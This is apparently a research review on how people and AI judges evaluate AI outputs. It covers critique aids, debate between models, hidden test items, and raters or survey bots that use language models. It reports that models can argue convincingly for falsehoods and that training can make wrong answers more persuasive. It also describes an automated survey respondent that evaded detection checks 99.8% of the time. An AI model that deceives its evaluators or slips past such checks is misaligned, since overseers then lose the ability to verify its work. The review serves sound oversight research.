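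If people's accuracy in each column stayed the same, they would be more accurate on average with explanations than with passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. Current models probably exceed that on many questions, so explanations may now be better on average. But a rater's main task is to catch the model's errors, and people caught 54% of them with the passages, compared with 35% with the explanation.

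When people saw arguments for both sides, they relied less on wrong explanations but also rejected correct ones. ChatGPT could make a convincing case for a falsehood. In one explanation, it supported a false claim by stating that a baseball manager ranked third in all-time wins, when he ranked fifth.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar aid at Google DeepMind. The assistant searched the web to check individual sentences from Gemini's answers, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of this output. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, where it was only about 60% accurate.

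Search results and quotations raised individual raters' accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. They helped when the assistant's verdict was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the quotations were often sound even then. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% on the sentences it got right but significantly lowered accuracy on the others, so there was no clear overall gain.

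In a later round, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with its confidence score made raters less accurate. Unaided raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all the sentences in that round, compared with 75.1% in the first. Practice probably explains much of the improvement, although weaker raters may have dropped out.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a debater can expose a falsehood more easily than an opponent can defend it. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser that argues for one answer, which is right half of the time. Three experiments have tested this with people:

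| Experiment | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: questions about stories | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues: claims about Covid-19 | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues: scientific and technical topics | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the largest gain, 28 percentage points. The judges could not read the stories, so without help they had little information and scored 60%. The debaters had the full text, and software marked their quotations as verified if they matched it. Judges scored 78% with a single adviser who had the same tool, and 88% with two debaters. Khan and colleagues note that without verified quotations, the debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story.

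Judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts with at least 75% confidence, they retained 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. A developer could send the remaining questions to someone who has time to read the source.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps people with strong prior beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on Covid-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged claims after questioning either two debaters or one adviser. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The paper's headline figure of 15.2 points for the mainstream group is the gap between debate and the single adviser. About half of that gap arose because the adviser made the group less accurate.

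When participants started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% kept their answer. But the experiment is only weak evidence that debate corrects biased judges. Before receiving any help, the sceptics were only 2.2 points less accurate than the mainstream group, so their general views must have had little effect on their accuracy on these claims. Rahman and colleagues also used climate claims, but only with AI judges.

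In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tied prior beliefs more closely to the question. For example, someone who thought supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed would probably misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each participant judged one debate, and the researchers balanced the number of participants who started with true and false general beliefs.

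Accuracy rose significantly after debate, but the participants had started below the 50% expected from guessing, and some might have improved just by reconsidering. Judging from the percentages, there were 92 participants, so the 95% interval around their final accuracy of 57.6% is about 47% to 68%, which includes chance. When Carro and colleagues added people who had read a debate before discussing it in a group, accuracy was 61.3%, which is better evidence of a modest benefit. The discussion itself did not improve accuracy, but weighting each person's vote by their confidence gave 65.3%.

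Jain and colleagues tested one form of debate in which raters saw two opposing outputs from their assistant, but the two sides could not reply to each other. Accuracy did not improve, and the raters may have ignored both outputs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four methods of oversight, including debate, all of which succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

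### Criteria, time and expertise

Precise criteria give raters something specific to check, so they don't have to rely on an overall impression. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors agreed more about the quality of critiques when they had a description of a known bug and could look for it in the critique.

Raters may also need several rounds to learn to apply criteria the same way. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), four of the researchers rated critiques of planned behavioural experiments. For critiques about structural errors, their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement, was 0.48 in the third round and 0.77 in the fourth. Agreement alone can't establish whether they became more accurate or only learned each other's habits.

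Extra time helps only if raters use it well. In the study by Si and colleagues, time spent and accuracy were almost unrelated (r = 0.099). The programmers at OpenAI missed many bugs despite taking nearly an hour, partly because they did not know the software libraries involved. Specialists therefore need to know the specific subject of the answer, as general experience in the field may not be enough.

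Screening can remove weak raters, but it also requires a standard to judge them by. Khan and colleagues cut their group from 30 raters to 21 based on agreement with other raters and the quality of written explanations. This method does not require known answers, but it could exclude someone who was right when the others shared a mistake.

Developers can also ask raters "Is it true?" separately from "Do I like it?". Putting both questions on the same form may not keep the judgments separate, because Hosking and colleagues found that a bad overall impression lowered people's ratings on other criteria. A developer could give the questions to different people and show the fact-checkers one sentence at a time, as Jain and colleagues did. The answer's tone and length would then influence the fact-checkers less, though a sentence can mislead out of context.

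### Hidden test items

An evaluator can estimate a rater's false approvals by mixing in answers whose correctness is known. Suppose a rater judges 1,000 ordinary answers along with 80 test answers, 40 wrong and 40 right, without knowing which are the test answers. The rater approves 12 of the wrong test answers (30%), 36 of the right ones (90%), and 780 of the ordinary answers.

If the rater treats ordinary answers in the same way, the share of them that are right, q, must satisfy:

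0.78 = 0.90q + 0.30(1 − q)

This gives q = 0.8, so about 200 of the ordinary answers are wrong, and the rater has approved 30% of those, or 60. The evaluator can't tell which 60, but now knows that about 8% (60/780) of the approved answers are probably wrong.

Forty wrong test answers give only a rough estimate. The rater's actual rate of false approvals could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. Even if the 90% figure is exact, the number of false approvals among the ordinary answers could then be anywhere from 30 to 120. The evaluator would need about four times as many wrong test answers to halve the width of the 18% to 45% range.

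The test answers must also be as hard to judge as the ordinary ones. Survey researchers often use attention checks, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree". People who fail these are more likely to answer carelessly elsewhere, according to *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising*. But a rater can pass every check and still miss a subtle error. Reusing mistakes that earlier raters caught makes the test too easy because it leaves out the ones they missed. McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were harder to spot than bugs raters had already caught, but that the inserted bugs differed from a model's natural errors.

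Someone also has to check the test items. In *FLAWS* (2025), AI models inserted errors into scientific papers, and 6 of 59 sampled insertions by Gemini 2.5 Pro were not valid errors. On such a test set, a perfect rater would appear to have a false approval rate of about 10%. The evaluator also needs new test items after each round of training, because training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing, as Wen and colleagues found.

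### AI judges in place of people

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges because human rating is slow and expensive. They usually validate an AI judge by comparing its scores with human ones. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) treat the human scores as ground truth and select which answers people should score, so that a small sample gives a good estimate of how well the judge agrees with human raters. Their method needed 32.5% fewer human scores than random selection, which matters when a cancer specialist's time can cost $500 an hour.

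Choosing an AI judge by how often it agrees with human raters can favor one that repeats the errors it was supposed to remove. Suppose 20% of the human labels are wrong because raters trusted a confident tone. A judge that made the same mistakes would agree with every label but be right only 80% of the time. A judge that was always right would agree with only 80% of the labels, so a developer who went by agreement would choose the less accurate judge.

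Developers can avoid this problem by testing AI judges on tasks with known answers. If developers insert a bug themselves, they know it is there even when human raters miss it, so the test can show that an AI judge is more accurate than people. On all 1,918 sentences that Jain and colleagues used, their AI system was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average rater and 80.6% for a majority vote. The gold labels came from more careful human raters, so this test was only partly independent of human error.

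Such tests can also expose faults in the judges. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared pairs of machine-learning research proposals that differed only by one planted flaw. The models missed many flaws, and their choices were affected by the order of the proposals. They also favoured specific, conventional designs, even when those features contained the flaw.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence that a judge will be reliable in practice. Known answers are easiest to obtain for tasks people can already check, but developers most need help with tasks people can't yet check. *Tampered ML* calls its own accuracy figures optimistic because real proposals can have several interacting flaws and no sound version to compare them with. Questions of values, such as whether a reply is too cold, have no known answer to test against.

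An aid that helps people may not help AI judges. In tests without instructed beliefs, Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. GPT-5.2 was far more accurate before debate than the human participants were after it, possibly because it had learned about the topics in training.

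People and AI judges can share the work. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI system's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used a majority vote of human raters. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the raters also saw quotations. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which probably inflates the result a little. Practice may explain some of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3%, because combined accuracy reached 90.3% with unaided raters in the later round.

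### Who is doing the rating?

People hired to label data may use a language model to do it. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising is easy to hand over to a model, so the share may have been lower for other work at the time.

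Software can now complete a whole survey by itself. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an automated respondent that evaded detection 99.8% of the time. It passed logic puzzles, instruction-following tests, and questions designed to reveal non-human respondents. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that most existing checks target inattention or misunderstanding, and that language models are good at following complex instructions.

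Such checks can slightly increase the share of automated respondents. Suppose 5% of respondents are automated and 99.8% of them pass, while 90% of the people pass. Automated respondents then make up 5.5% of those who remain, because the checks have removed careless people but almost no automated respondents.

Westwood showed what an automated respondent can do, but not how common they are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he and others overstate the danger. One of these critics works for Prolific, which supplies online participants, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on an analysis that found little sign of infiltration so far. Two Prolific employees co-wrote the analysis, but an outside researcher called it rigorous. Human fraud is an older problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's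 *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher describes apparent bots that were really people abroad who knew little English and were trying to earn money.

To estimate how many survey responses come from AI agents, researchers need to know how often their detection tests wrongly flag real people and how often they catch AI agents. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* describes a suitable design. The researchers gave 12 tests to people whose identity they had verified in person, to several AI agents, and to participants from seven online platforms. Some tests recorded typing patterns, and others hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read.

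Hidden test items may not reveal raters who secretly use a language model, because a capable model could answer the items correctly. Those raters' verdicts might be accurate, but they could not serve as an independent check on an AI judge. Suppose an AI judge agrees with people's own ratings 70% of the time, but 40% of the ratings collected are copied from the same model as the judge. Measured agreement would be 82% (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 100%), even though the judge had not improved.
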